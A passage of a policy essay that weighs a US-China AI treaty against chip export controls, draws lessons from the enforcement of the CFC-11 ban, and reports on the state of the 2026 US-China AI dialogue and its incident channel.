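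Their evidence for the claim about trade is thin, a single article on the decline of American telecoms equipment makers. China's long toleration of Li Fangwei's missile exports and of pirated goods supports the claim better. But China did close illegal CFC-11 plants, and emissions fell. They are also too confident in American courts, since the Supreme Court let Texas execute José Medellín despite the International Court of Justice's *Avena* judgment.

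Dodge and Hochberg's alternative to a treaty is to deny China advanced chips and cloud computing. That would require Washington to police many of the same private sellers and data centres as a treaty would. They call the present controls leaky, in a section they say the AI model Claude largely wrote. Both policies will fail if governments can't police these companies. If governments can, the remaining objection to a treaty is mainly about whether Beijing would want to comply.

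### Which lessons carry over

The best lesson from CFC-11 is to control the raw material, which for AI means starting with the few factories that make advanced chips. The largest data centres are also much easier to find than the village workshops in the CFC-11 case, because they are so big and use so much electricity. That advantage disappears for clusters of a few hundred chips and for chips already smuggled. Foreign scientists also couldn't detect a hidden training run by measuring the atmosphere, as they did with CFC-11 emissions.

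Closing the site may not end an AI breach. Demolishing a CFC-11 plant stopped it from making more gas, but a company can copy a finished model onto other computers within hours, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Inspectors therefore have to stop a banned training run before it finishes, so a delay of years, as with CFC-11, would be far too long.

Governments also have more to gain from an AI breach than China's government had from illegal foam production. The US and Chinese governments both regard AI as a source of economic and military power, and each would benefit if one of its companies secretly moved ahead. Observers should therefore start out more suspicious than in the CFC-11 case that a government is tolerating the breach. A government that wants to dispel that suspicion will need to let foreigners see the data centres, because raids and fines by its own police will persuade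 few people.

### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China are still far from a treaty of this kind. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, at the White House, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue, according to official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to a Chinese account reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

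On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI would move forward when the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The announced terms do not oblige either government to restrain any company.

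Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out. The channel will also depend on private companies. A government that doesn't detect an incident itself can't warn the other side until the developer reports it, and OpenAI was slow to report one in Australia.
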